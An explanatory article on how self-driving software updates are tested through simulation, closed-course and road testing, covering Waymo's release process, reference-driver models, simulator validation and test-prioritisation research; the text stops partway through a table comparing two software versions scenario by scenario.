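# Testing self-driving software after each update: simulation, closed courses, and how simulators are checked against real vehicles

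## What a software update changes and where it can be tested

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while engaged. Its developer builds it for an operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive. After cars enter service, engineers retrain neural networks on new recordings, correct faults, extend the domain to new streets or to rain, and sometimes fit different sensors. Each version they consider for the fleet is a release candidate. They check it partly by regression testing, repeating earlier tests to find out whether something that worked before has stopped working.

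### How a change in one part spreads

Driving software runs in a loop. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw measurements. Perception software turns these into objects, lanes and traffic lights, and localization software estimates where the car is. The system then predicts how other road users will move, plans a path and speed, and converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car's movement changes what the sensors measure, and the loop repeats. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this loop alongside a monitoring channel that can approve a planned movement, reject it or switch to a minimal-risk fallback. End-to-end systems replace some or all of these stages with a model trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

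Each stage depends on the output of the one before it, including that stage's consistent errors. If a detector has always placed pedestrians half a metre too close, engineers will have tuned the planner to compensate, and a more accurate detector will cause the car to leave pedestrians less room.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained the same perception network twice on the same simulated data, changing only the random starting values. The two networks labelled the scene about equally well, with an overlap with the correct labels of 0.586 and 0.593, where 1 is perfect, so a test of the new network by itself would have found nothing wrong. But when the new network was connected to the driving policy that had learned to work with the old one, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100. This score combines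 the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The policy took in a set of learned numbers, not a list of objects, and the new network encoded the same content in different numbers. Adding a very small adapter layer between the network and the policy brought the score back to 98.51, so the new network's output had contained the information the policy needed. The result comes from one scenario in the CARLA simulator, a right turn and a merge into dense traffic. An interface made of learned numbers is also unusually fragile, and a system that passes on a list of objects and positions would not break in this way.

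Retraining can also disturb behaviour within a single component. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), Li, Mao and colleagues retrained existing planners on recordings of real driving, one group of scenarios at a time. Updating the PlanTF planner on one group flipped the pass or fail result in an average of 26 to 29% of the test scenarios outside that group. The overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points, because new passes offset most of the new failures. Some of the flipping is noise, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the same effect outside driving, where an updated module that was no worse on average still flipped individual decisions later in the system. An average score is therefore weak evidence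 that an update is harmless, so engineers have to compare the versions scenario by scenario, and they need a great many scenarios.

### Simulation, closed course and public road

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, lists simulation, closed-course testing and public-road testing as three basic types of test for a whole system in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). United Nations working groups use the same three and add an audit, according to *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023), a French government paper.

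Simulation is inexpensive and repeatable. Engineers can simulate a child stepping out from behind a van ten thousand times, at different speeds and in different light, on many computers at once, without endangering anyone. But *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the results are only as accurate as the models of the road, traffic, sensors and car.

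A closed course is a private track where crews stage scenarios with real vehicles, dummies and soft targets. The tyres, brakes and sensors are real, so it is a good place to measure how the car stops. Waymo uses closed courses, among other methods, to check its braking and steering actuators. Every run takes people, space and time, so crews can test far fewer cases on a track than in a simulator. They also choose the scenarios in advance, so track tests rarely include a situation that nobody thought of.

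*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calls extensive road testing essential because real conditions are so varied and unpredictable. However, dangerous moments on the road are rare, nobody can repeat them exactly, and other road users share the risk of the failures the test is meant to find. These drawbacks help explain why Waymo has done most of its driving in simulation. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

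### Why road miles cannot clear every update

Suppose that the chance of a fatal crash is r in every mile, and that one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − r)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far that a car with rate r would come through cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

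The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If we count each death as one crash, r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. The "95%" describes how demanding the test is, not the chance that the car is safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive this distance. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need five months, but it would have to drive all those miles on public roads with the version whose safety is in question, and with no further updates. These figures assume no fatal crashes. One fatal crash would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting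 the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. Comparing a new version with the previous one is even harder, because the older version's rate is also an estimate.

Less serious events require fewer test miles. Police-reported crashes occur at a rate of 190 per 100 million miles, for which the same formula gives only 1.6 million miles. Road driving can therefore show fairly soon that an update has made ordinary collisions much more common, though it cannot do so for deaths.

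The formula also assumes that r stays the same for all n miles, and an update may change it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires that the testing behind a reliability claim use the same software version. According to the paper, data from earlier versions of machine-learned parts are probably unusable, because nobody can explain in enough detail what has changed inside them. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao write that in practice assessors tend either to carry over the whole record or to throw it away, and they find both choices unsatisfactory.

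Zhao and colleagues worked out a middle way. Their method takes a few beliefs that an assessor can defend and then assumes the worst case consistent with them. In their example the developer is 90% sure, before any road testing, that version A causes deaths at no more than a hundredth of the human rate. Given that belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as human drivers. Version B then replaces it:

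| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

By the last figure, B needs more miles than A did, even though A has already built up a clean record, because the calculation assumes the worst case. It assigns all of the 20% doubt to the possibility that A was nearly perfect and B is slightly too dangerous, and no number of clean miles by A is evidence against that. The exact figures depend on the strong initial belief of 90%.

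Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find a similar reduction when the season changes rather than the software. Given 90% confidence that the vehicle performs no worse in summer than in winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provided as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

It matters a great deal whether the assessor can be 99% sure, or only 80% sure, that the updated software, B, is no worse than the previous version, A. Because B has no road miles of its own before release, that confidence has to come from analysis of the change and from tests in simulation and on closed courses, and it is limited by the quality of those tests.

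### Kinds of simulated test

Much simulation starts from recorded drives. In log re-simulation, engineers rebuild a situation from one of these recordings and run the new software on it. In the simplest form, called open-loop, the software receives the recorded inputs, and engineers compare its planned path with the path the driver took. The software's decisions don't affect the inputs that follow, so a small steering error can't grow into a large one during the test.

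Closed-loop simulation, in which the software's actions change what it senses next, can reverse a conclusion drawn from open-loop testing. In *ContinualDrive*, Li and colleagues scored the same retrained PlanTF planners both ways. Of the 12 final versions, 6 had lower open-loop error than the planner they started from, but all 12 scored worse than it in closed loop.

Closed-loop tests still need a way to determine how other road users behave. In some of these tests, the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements for 20 seconds. If the new software brakes where the original driver did not, a recorded car behind will keep going and hit it, and engineers learn little about the software from the collision. In other runs, the simulated vehicles adjusted their speed to the traffic ahead using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, but pedestrians and cyclists still repeated their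 recorded movements. Engineers also use recordings for counterfactual simulation, which estimates what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Waymo, for example, simulates what its car would have done if the safety driver had not taken over.

Another set of terms describes how much of the real car takes part:

- Software-in-the-loop testing connects the driving software to a simulated car in a simulated world. The CARLA test of the retrained perception network by Li and colleagues was of this kind.
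- Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical parts, often the car's computer. Danny Shapiro of the chip maker NVIDIA describes a rig in Axios' *To be safe in the real world* in which one server simulates the road and another contains the computer that will later go into the car. The computer's driving commands go back to the simulator 30 times a second. Such a rig can expose software that is too slow for the chip it has to run on, which a faster office machine would hide.
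- Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a physical car into a partly or fully virtual environment. On the AD-VILS platform the car steers, brakes and locates itself for real, while the traffic and the perception inputs are simulated.

These names are used loosely. Sim-on-Wheels also places a real car among virtual road users, but unlike AD-VILS, it includes the car's real sensors in the test.

### Six parts of a test

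Lambertenghi and colleagues, who reviewed 235 studies, avoid this vagueness by dividing every test into six parts, each of which may be real, simulated or a mixture. The mismatches in the right-hand column are examples.

| Part | What it covers | How a simulated version might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road layout, weather, light | Lane markings are crisp where the real ones have worn away |
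| Actors | Other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and their behaviour | Drivers never hesitate or wave someone through |
| Perception | Sensors and the observations they supply | Lidar shows no spray behind a lorry |
| Localization | The estimate of the car's position and motion | The position is exact, with no satellite error |
| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle and the car's physical response | Brake force arrives without delay |
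| Computer and control | The onboard computer and the driving software | Processing takes no time |

A test that uses five real parts and simulates the sixth can still mislead if the update affects the simulated part. For example, if an update makes the car brake later, the test needs an accurate model of the brakes far more than realistic shop fronts.

Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. The reality gap is the difference between a simulated result and its real counterpart. Engineers narrow this gap through calibration, adjusting the simulator's parameters until its results match a set of measurements. For example, they might fit a brake model's delay and maximum force to twenty recorded stops on dry asphalt. A good match with those stops is only weak evidence that the model is accurate, because the engineers chose the parameters to produce it.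 Simulator validation therefore compares the calibrated model with measurements that weren't used to calibrate it, such as stops from a higher speed or on a wet surface. A good match in validation supports using the simulator only for conditions similar to those tested.

A simulator can closely match a real car's stopping distance and still give a different pass or fail result. A half-metre error doesn't matter when the car stops ten metres short of a pedestrian, but it can change the result when the car stops thirty centimetres short. If the software passes in simulation but fails in reality, the simulator has given false confidence. A failure that occurs only in simulation is a false alarm, and it sends engineers looking for a defect that the software doesn't have. One simulator can produce both errors if its brakes are too strong and its pedestrians too reckless.

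## What developers say they do before releasing an update

The fullest public account of how a developer clears an update is Waymo's October 2020 paper on its safety methods. Waymo was operating on a much smaller scale then, having driven 74,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. In September 2026, it put its total at 270 million autonomous miles (Waymo, 2026). The company has since changed its criteria, its simulator and the human driver model it uses as a benchmark, but the order of the steps is much the same.

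### A release candidate at Waymo in 2020

Waymo's engineers first ran the candidate software through sets of scenarios, each built around an ability such as avoiding a collision. They took some scenarios from recordings of driving on public roads and closed courses, and built others from scratch in the simulator. Crews also drove candidate software selectively on a closed course, but Waymo did not explain how it chose what to repeat there.

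A scenario set contains only the situations that someone thought to include. Waymo therefore added what it calls a simulated deployment, an estimate of how the candidate software would perform driverless in a particular operational design domain (ODD). In one version, engineers re-simulated recorded drives with the new software. In the other, the candidate drove on public roads with a safety driver, and engineers simulated only what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. Re-simulation covers far more miles, but supervised driving is more credible because the candidate controls the car nearly all the time. Waymo wrote that neither simulation nor driving alone could support a confident decision.

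The engineers used these runs to estimate how often the car would collide, fail to finish a trip or break a traffic rule. They sorted the predicted collisions by severity and compared the rates with human benchmarks. The predictions also depend on a model of how other road users would respond to the new software, and Waymo acknowledged a fair degree of uncertainty in both this model and the human benchmarks. It said it continually checks the simulator's assumptions on a track, including the car's response to hard braking, but gave no results.

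Waymo then made a readiness determination, a formal decision on whether the system could go into service. It required one for every new software version, major hardware change, significant expansion of the ODD or removal of the safety driver. Managers set performance criteria beforehand, examined the results of every method and used their judgement to combine them. If they were not satisfied, they delayed the release while engineers dealt with the problem. When the company moved to driverless operation, it started on a small scale and expanded as the results came in. Engineers on call day and night could restrict part or all of the fleet if reports from the road suggested a danger.

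### Staging a near-collision

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of Waymo's scenario programmes in much more detail than the company has given for the rest. Every scenario starts with a surprising action by someone else, such as a driver running a red light, and the ADS has to respond at once. Waymo tests sensor failures and other faults in its own car separately.

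Most scenarios begin on a track. For example, Waymo added one in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd and steps in front of the car. It did so for San Francisco and central Phoenix, where its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. For each scenario, a test request specifies how each participant should move and how fast. The crew rehearses with only one participant moving at a time, and marks the last point at which the car can brake and a line that the others must not cross. A car then records the scene with its sensors while the participants keep a safe distance. If the scene is too dangerous for people, a mannequin replaces the pedestrian. Engineers can then change the other road users' positions or speeds in simulation until the car has to brake hard or swerve.

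The recording supplies real sensor noise without putting anyone in danger. However, when engineers move a pedestrian in the recorded scene, the simulator has to redraw some of the sensor data, and the realism of the new scene depends partly on how well it does this. Some scenes are too fast to stage or need something the track lacks, such as a tram, so engineers simulate all the sensor data for them. The share of these fully synthetic scenarios was already growing in 2022.

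The simulator runs the car's own perception, prediction and planning software with a model of the vehicle's movement. Because it does not run in real time, it could make the software look faster than it is. Engineers therefore delay each module by an amount it exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. They also ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software to measure how much the scores vary by chance. In 95% of comparisons, the collision score changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in a group, and the serious-injury score by no more than 0.6%. A larger change between two software versions is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

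For the launch of driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo's test library contained more than 13,000 scenarios. Reviewers compared them with 419 conflicts from test drives. In each conflict, a safety driver had taken over, and a simulation without the takeover had ended in a collision. The library had no equivalent for 106 of the conflicts, including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps. The library still lacked about a quarter of the conflicts after being in development since 2016, which is a strong argument for supervised driving before a launch in a new city.

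### The attentive human driver

No driver could avoid some of these collisions, so a raw count of them would reveal little. Waymo compares the ADS with a simulated human called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is sober, awake and already looking at the danger, which no real driver manages all the time. Its response time follows a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × ramp-up time

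The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. It is shorter when a car pulls out of a driveway quickly than when one pulls out slowly, so NIEON responds sooner to the quick one. Researchers fitted the line to data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Waymo adjusts *a* to make the comparison stricter or easier. A smaller value makes the reference driver respond faster, and Waymo uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. The simulator then runs braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing how each would end.

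Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, on both collisions and likely serious injuries. A crash between vehicles counted as likely to cause serious injury if the predicted probability was at least 5%. The threshold was 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The ADS could hit someone whom NIEON would have avoided and still pass, provided it did better than NIEON in another scenario in the same group. A group score can therefore hide changes from pass to fail like those Li and colleagues found in retrained planners.

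The test also leaves out some of the harm that an evasive manoeuvre can cause. If the car brakes hard for a pedestrian and a lorry runs into the back of it, that collision does not count, because the method does not predict what the lorry driver would do. An update that brakes harder could improve its score while making rear-end collisions more likely. Waymo would have to detect this with other tests, such as simulated deployments.

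Waymo also compares each candidate with the previous release, and the results need interpretation. In one group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, the candidate had more simulated collisions than its predecessor. The older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new version braked earlier and harder. The change in braking also changed when NIEON began its own manoeuvre, and measured against NIEON, the candidate did worse than its predecessor by one collision. Reviewers judged the new behaviour more cautious and ordered no further tests because the candidate still met the criterion. A new version can therefore pass despite doing worse than the old one, but keeping the scenarios fixed makes the change visible.

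In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler. NIEON prevented 10 of the collisions and removed 84% of the serious-injury risk, which suggests that it is a demanding standard, well above the ordinary driver. The Waymo system prevented 12 and removed 93%. The two-collision difference is small, and the study first appeared in 2022, so it provides little evidence about current software.

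In June 2026 Waymo introduced ReD, a reference driver it now uses to assess collision avoidance (Waymo, 2026). NIEON mainly models when a person responds, while ReD also models what the person expects other road users to do and how the person chooses between braking, swerving and doing both.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) explains the research behind it. The simulated driver continually predicts several possible paths for the other car, assuming at first that it will obey the rules of the road. When events differ from the predicted and preferred outcomes, a measure of surprise builds up, and once it passes a threshold the driver makes a new plan. The model also allows 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals.

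The researchers tuned the model by hand to match how people responded when a car ahead braked suddenly and when an oncoming car crossed into their lane. To validate the model, they kept the same settings and tested it on a car pulling out at a junction without giving way. It closely reproduced how people had responded in a driving simulator. The study covers only three kinds of conflict, and four of its seven authors work at Waymo. Changing the reference driver also changes the standard a release has to meet. To compare a new release with an old one that Waymo had scored against NIEON, engineers would have to score both against the same model.

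### What Waymo repeats on a track

Before each launch of driverless operation that Kusano and colleagues describe, crews repeated about 70 of the scenarios on a track with real cars running the same candidate software. A specialist sat at the wheel but let the car continue even if it was about to hit something, so the crews could use only soft targets such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins. Waymo required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions in total as the track tests did. In most scenarios, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. In a braking test, a simulated car that is ahead of the real one has slowed down less, so the simulator errs toward overstating the risk of a collision.

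Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator's collision estimates were conservative, but they do not publish how often individual results differed between the simulator and the track, and totals can hide those differences. If two mannequins were hit only on the track and three others only in the simulator, the simulator would meet the first condition, with three collisions against two, even though it had missed two collisions that happened on the track. The mannequin tests also provide little evidence about conflicts with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the library. Waymo linked this check to the start of driverless operation rather than to each release, because repeating large numbers of track tests every time would take too long.

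Emergencies can be hard to stage on a test track. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's car through tests that the safety-rating programme Euro NCAP and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had designed for driver-assistance features. The car avoided contact in every run, but the crews often struggled to create the intended emergency. In one test, a child mannequin was supposed to run out from behind two parked cars, but Waymo's car detected the mannequin before it went behind them and slowed down early. The crew parked two more cars there, blocked the gaps underneath, covered the signs on the track and deleted a junction from the car's map. These changes were reasonable, but they show how much the people running a track test can affect its difficulty.

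### What changed in Waymo's process after 2020

In 2023 Waymo published its method for building a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues set it out in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Two years later, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, listed the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a release:

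| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | Weak points an attacker could use, and the likely consequences |
| Verification and validation | Whether written requirements have passed their tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against the reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against human drivers and earlier releases |
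| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in real or simulated driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
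| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring for new dangers during operation |

Several of these criteria depend on simulation, but none measures the simulator's own accuracy. A candidate could meet its predicted collision target because the simulated brakes were too strong, and the result would not reveal the error.

The owner of each method writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after seeing a bad result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and a single failed indicator seldom determines the decision. However, Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted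 one already under way, but they do not describe the events.

The board can attach conditions to its approval, such as excluding denser fog from the ODD, introducing the release gradually, capping the fleet's total mileage and dividing the miles among cities. A cap limits the harm if the crash rate turns out to be higher than predicted. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a gradual rollout could reveal a sharp rise in ordinary collisions fairly quickly, though not in deaths.

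Reviewers also use road data from earlier releases if those versions remain "behaviorally relevant" to the new one, but the paper gives no rule for deciding which versions qualify. The published criteria for which updates need a review have also become less clear. The 2020 paper required a determination for any new software version, whereas Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to "safety-relevant software updates" without defining them. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether a small update now gets a shorter review.

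The tools for testing updates have changed more than the release procedure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned evaluation model, the Critic, that searches road recordings for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them to retrain the driving software. It then runs the new version in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone, before the version goes to the safety review. Waymo (2026) has since added a generative world model to its simulation tools.

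Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that simply replaying recordings is insufficient and that closed-loop simulation is critical. It also says it has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. Retraining one of these models could change several abilities at once, which makes testing the whole system more important.

The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has never learned to recognise some unusual vehicle, the driving software may fail to react to it, the simulator may never produce it and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo acknowledges a related danger, writing that without a discerning Critic, its software risks "grading its own homework". As safeguards, Waymo keeps explicit lists of objects and road features inside the model, which other software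 can check, and feeds in data from real driverless trips. The shared origin still makes comparisons with independent physical measurements especially valuable.

### What other developers disclose

Other companies have published less detail on how an individual update gets from testing to release. BMW comes closest to Waymo in describing a framework it has applied to a product. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) covers the development and release of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. According to the paper, its examples sacrifice some realism for clarity, particularly in their numbers, so they illustrate the reasoning but are not a reliable guide to BMW's release thresholds.

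Aurora and Gatik, which develop self-driving lorries, have also published material on their safety cases. According to Favarò and colleagues, Aurora has shared the structure and topics of its case, and Gatik has committed to having its safety determination validated. Readers can learn from a structure which questions a company intends to answer before a release, but not what result would stop the release.

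Tesla, by contrast, relies on evidence from its customers' cars. In *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (2024), Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues describe how Tesla runs new networks in "shadow mode", where they process the car's sensor data without controlling the car. More than 200 triggers pick out moments when a network's estimates look inconsistent. Tesla collects the data from these moments, labels it automatically, retrains the network, evaluates it and puts it back into shadow mode.

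Shadow mode uses real sensors on real roads, so it avoids the errors of a sensor simulator. But it is an open-loop test, so it has the weakness found in the ContinualDrive experiments. Letting software tested in shadow mode control the car therefore requires a further safety argument, and Ullrich and colleagues found that Tesla had published none. They describe no closed-course test in the cycle and no result that would block a release.

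Raquel Urtasun, the founder of Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, told Axios for *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) that the company's simulator had achieved a "realism score" of 99.7% in its own paired tests. The score reflects how closely the vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality. Waymo told Axios only that internal benchmarks show its world model to be the most realistic to date. A single percentage is hard to interpret, because close agreement during hours of steady cruising could produce a high average even if the simulator were wrong in the last metre before a pedestrian.

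### The dispute over the evidence

Axios also interviewed two critics of the industry's reliance on learned simulators. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, said that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris". Cummings argued that only testing can show whether such models are good enough, and that companies do too little of it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of AI in physical systems, asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

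The objection to circular validation is difficult to settle because so little of the data is public. Axios noted that other companies do not share measurements like Waabi's, and in 2020 Waymo described its collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics as proprietary. Favarò and colleagues also left the numerical targets out of the 2025 paper, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on which metrics to use. That is a reason to be careful about setting a common pass mark, but it does not explain why a company could not publish how often its simulator and its track tests disagree.

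Waymo replied to the critics by citing its safety record. It told Axios that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had been in a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers would have been, and a thirteenth as many crashes injuring pedestrians. This record is evidence that the release process does not regularly let dangerous versions through. But it reflects everything Waymo does, including supervised driving, gradual rollout and monitoring, so it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed. Because the record is collected after release, it also can't show whether the simulator would catch a fault in the next update.

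Waymo released research code for its new reference driver under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can examine how this simulated human behaves. But they cannot reproduce a release score without Waymo's scenarios, simulator and driving software.

Waymo (2025) reports that auditors from the testing company TÜV SÜD reviewed the safety-case programme's policies, interviewed staff and checked that teams applied the policies consistently. The auditors concluded that the programme followed an industry best-practice guide and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases. The audit is better evidence that the process exists and that people follow it than Waymo's word alone. But as Waymo describes the audit, the auditors did not rerun scenarios or measure the simulator's errors, so a well-managed process could have passed even if the simulator modelled braking inaccurately.

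## Experiments on repeated testing inside simulators

University researchers publish more about failed tests than companies do, because many use driving software and simulators that anyone can download. Their systems are much simpler than a robotaxi's. Results from simulation alone can show how reliable a testing procedure is, but not whether a real car would behave the same way.

### A racing team's update routine

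The racing team of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia enters driverless cars in the Indy Autonomous Challenge and the Abu Dhabi Racing League. Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, describe what happens when an engineer changes the code. The engineer submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared software, and this automatically starts a series of steps:

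1. One program checks the formatting of the code and another compiles it.
2. The new software drives a basic scenario in the simulator. It leaves the pits, laps the track at a gradually rising performance limit and returns.
3. If a tag marks the change as affecting overtaking, for example, the software also drives a batch of overtaking scenarios.
4. A script reads the logs and applies the pass criteria.
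5. If any run fails any test, the whole check fails. The engineer repeats the failed run locally, corrects the code and submits it again, which restarts the process.

The script checks whether the car left the track, hit an opponent, stopped without a command, strayed too far from its planned path or slid too much. Most of these tests compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Engineers can adjust the thresholds for each scenario or switch tests off. When they simulate a broken sensor, an error message is the correct response, so they check only that the car stops without leaving the track.

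To simulate such faults, the team intercepts messages between parts of the software and delays, distorts or blocks them. In one scenario on the Las Vegas oval, the car approaches an opponent at 270 km/h while the opponent is driving at 220 km/h. The car loses its satellite and optical sensors, and its motion sensors and lidar-based position estimate run 100 milliseconds late. It wobbles, but overtakes the opponent and stops safely. When the lidar-based estimate is 500 milliseconds late, the car hits the opponent and leaves the track. By raising the delay in steps, engineers can find the point at which each software version fails, and so notice a loss of safety margin before it changes a test's pass-or-fail result.

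The team also turned a real fault into a simulation test. At the Yas Marina circuit in April 2024, a 400-millisecond gap in the motion-sensor data disrupted the car's lidar-based position estimate. The car detected the problem and stopped. Engineers then reproduced the gap in simulation and let the simulated car keep driving. It stayed close to its true path for a while and stopped only when the uncertainty in its position estimate passed a safety limit.

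The routine leaves much untested. The simulator does not produce lidar or camera data, so it cannot test the software that interprets that data. Opponents are "ghosts" that the car can drive through, and the script checks for overlaps afterwards. For the first three seconds of each run, the software receives the car's true position and ignores all errors, because the localization software needs time to start. Lambertini and colleagues do not say how many faulty changes the routine has caught.

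### Choosing which tests to run first

The Modena simulator runs two to four times faster than real time, depending on the computer and on whether the localization software is included. This is fast enough to run a few scenarios per change, but a developer with thousands of scenarios has to decide which to run first. Tags work only if someone knows what a change affects, and the retrained perception network that Li and colleagues tested in CARLA shows how hard those effects can be to foresee. Researchers have therefore built tools that predict which tests are likely to fail.

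*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five test-selection tools for a software-testing conference. Each test was a simulated road for the car to follow. The organisers took 32,580 tests, in 36 suites, from *SensoDat* (2024), a dataset of completed simulation runs. The tools could learn from 80% of the tests in a suite and then had to pick out likely failures among the rest. As a baseline, a random selector picked each test with a 50% probability.

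| Tool | Tests selected | Share of these that failed | Simulated seconds per failure | Failures found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selector | 88 | 38% | 156 | 33 |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 | 32 |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 | 25 |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 | 39 |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 73 | 10 |
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 | 55 |

The figures are averages per suite. The last column is approximate because it multiplies the average number of tests selected by the average share that failed. It is not one of the competition's measures. The random selector ran about half the tests and found about 33 failures, which implies roughly 67 in total. ITS4SDC found most of them. The share of selected tests that failed was nearly as high for DRVN Tool, but it missed more than 50 failures. None of the competition's measures counted missed failures, although these matter more than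 wasted computing when deciding whether to approve a release.

In the next edition, which Aryan, Starace and colleagues describe in *ICST Tool Competition 2026*, the tools had to put a whole suite in order, with likely failures first. The main measure was the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions of the failing tests) / (*n* × *m*) + 1 / (2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tests and *m* is the number that fail. In a suite of ten tests where two fail, running the failing tests first gives 0.9, running them last gives 0.1, and a random order gives 0.5 on average.

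RoadFury scored 0.80, EagleSemble 0.78, RTE4SDC 0.77 and KSERESNET 0.62. However, EagleSemble returned a valid order in only 521 of 3,600 attempts, and its average covers only those. With RoadFury's order, the first failure came after an average of 52 seconds of simulated driving, compared with 146 seconds for a random order. The last came after 3,273 seconds, compared with 5,781. A good order therefore lets engineers see a failure sooner, but they still have to run much of the suite to find every failure.

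Neither competition compared an old version of the driving software with a new one. The tools learned which roads are difficult. For example, Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026) explain in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* that ITEP4SDC predicts failure from a road's curvature, angles and length. A sharp bend is likely to be hard for both versions, but a regression could occur on a gentle bend that the old version always handled. Research presented at the 2026 SANER software-engineering conference partly addresses this by grouping similar roads and keeping representatives of each group. Even so, predictions based on the old version's failures give engineers little reason to skip the remaining tests before a release.

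### Comparing two versions scenario by scenario

Suppose that engineers run both versions on the same 10,000 scenarios. The old version fails 120 and the new one 110, which looks like a small improvement. Sorting the scenarios by both verdicts gives a different picture:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 9,840 | 40 |
| **Old version fails** | 50 | 70 |

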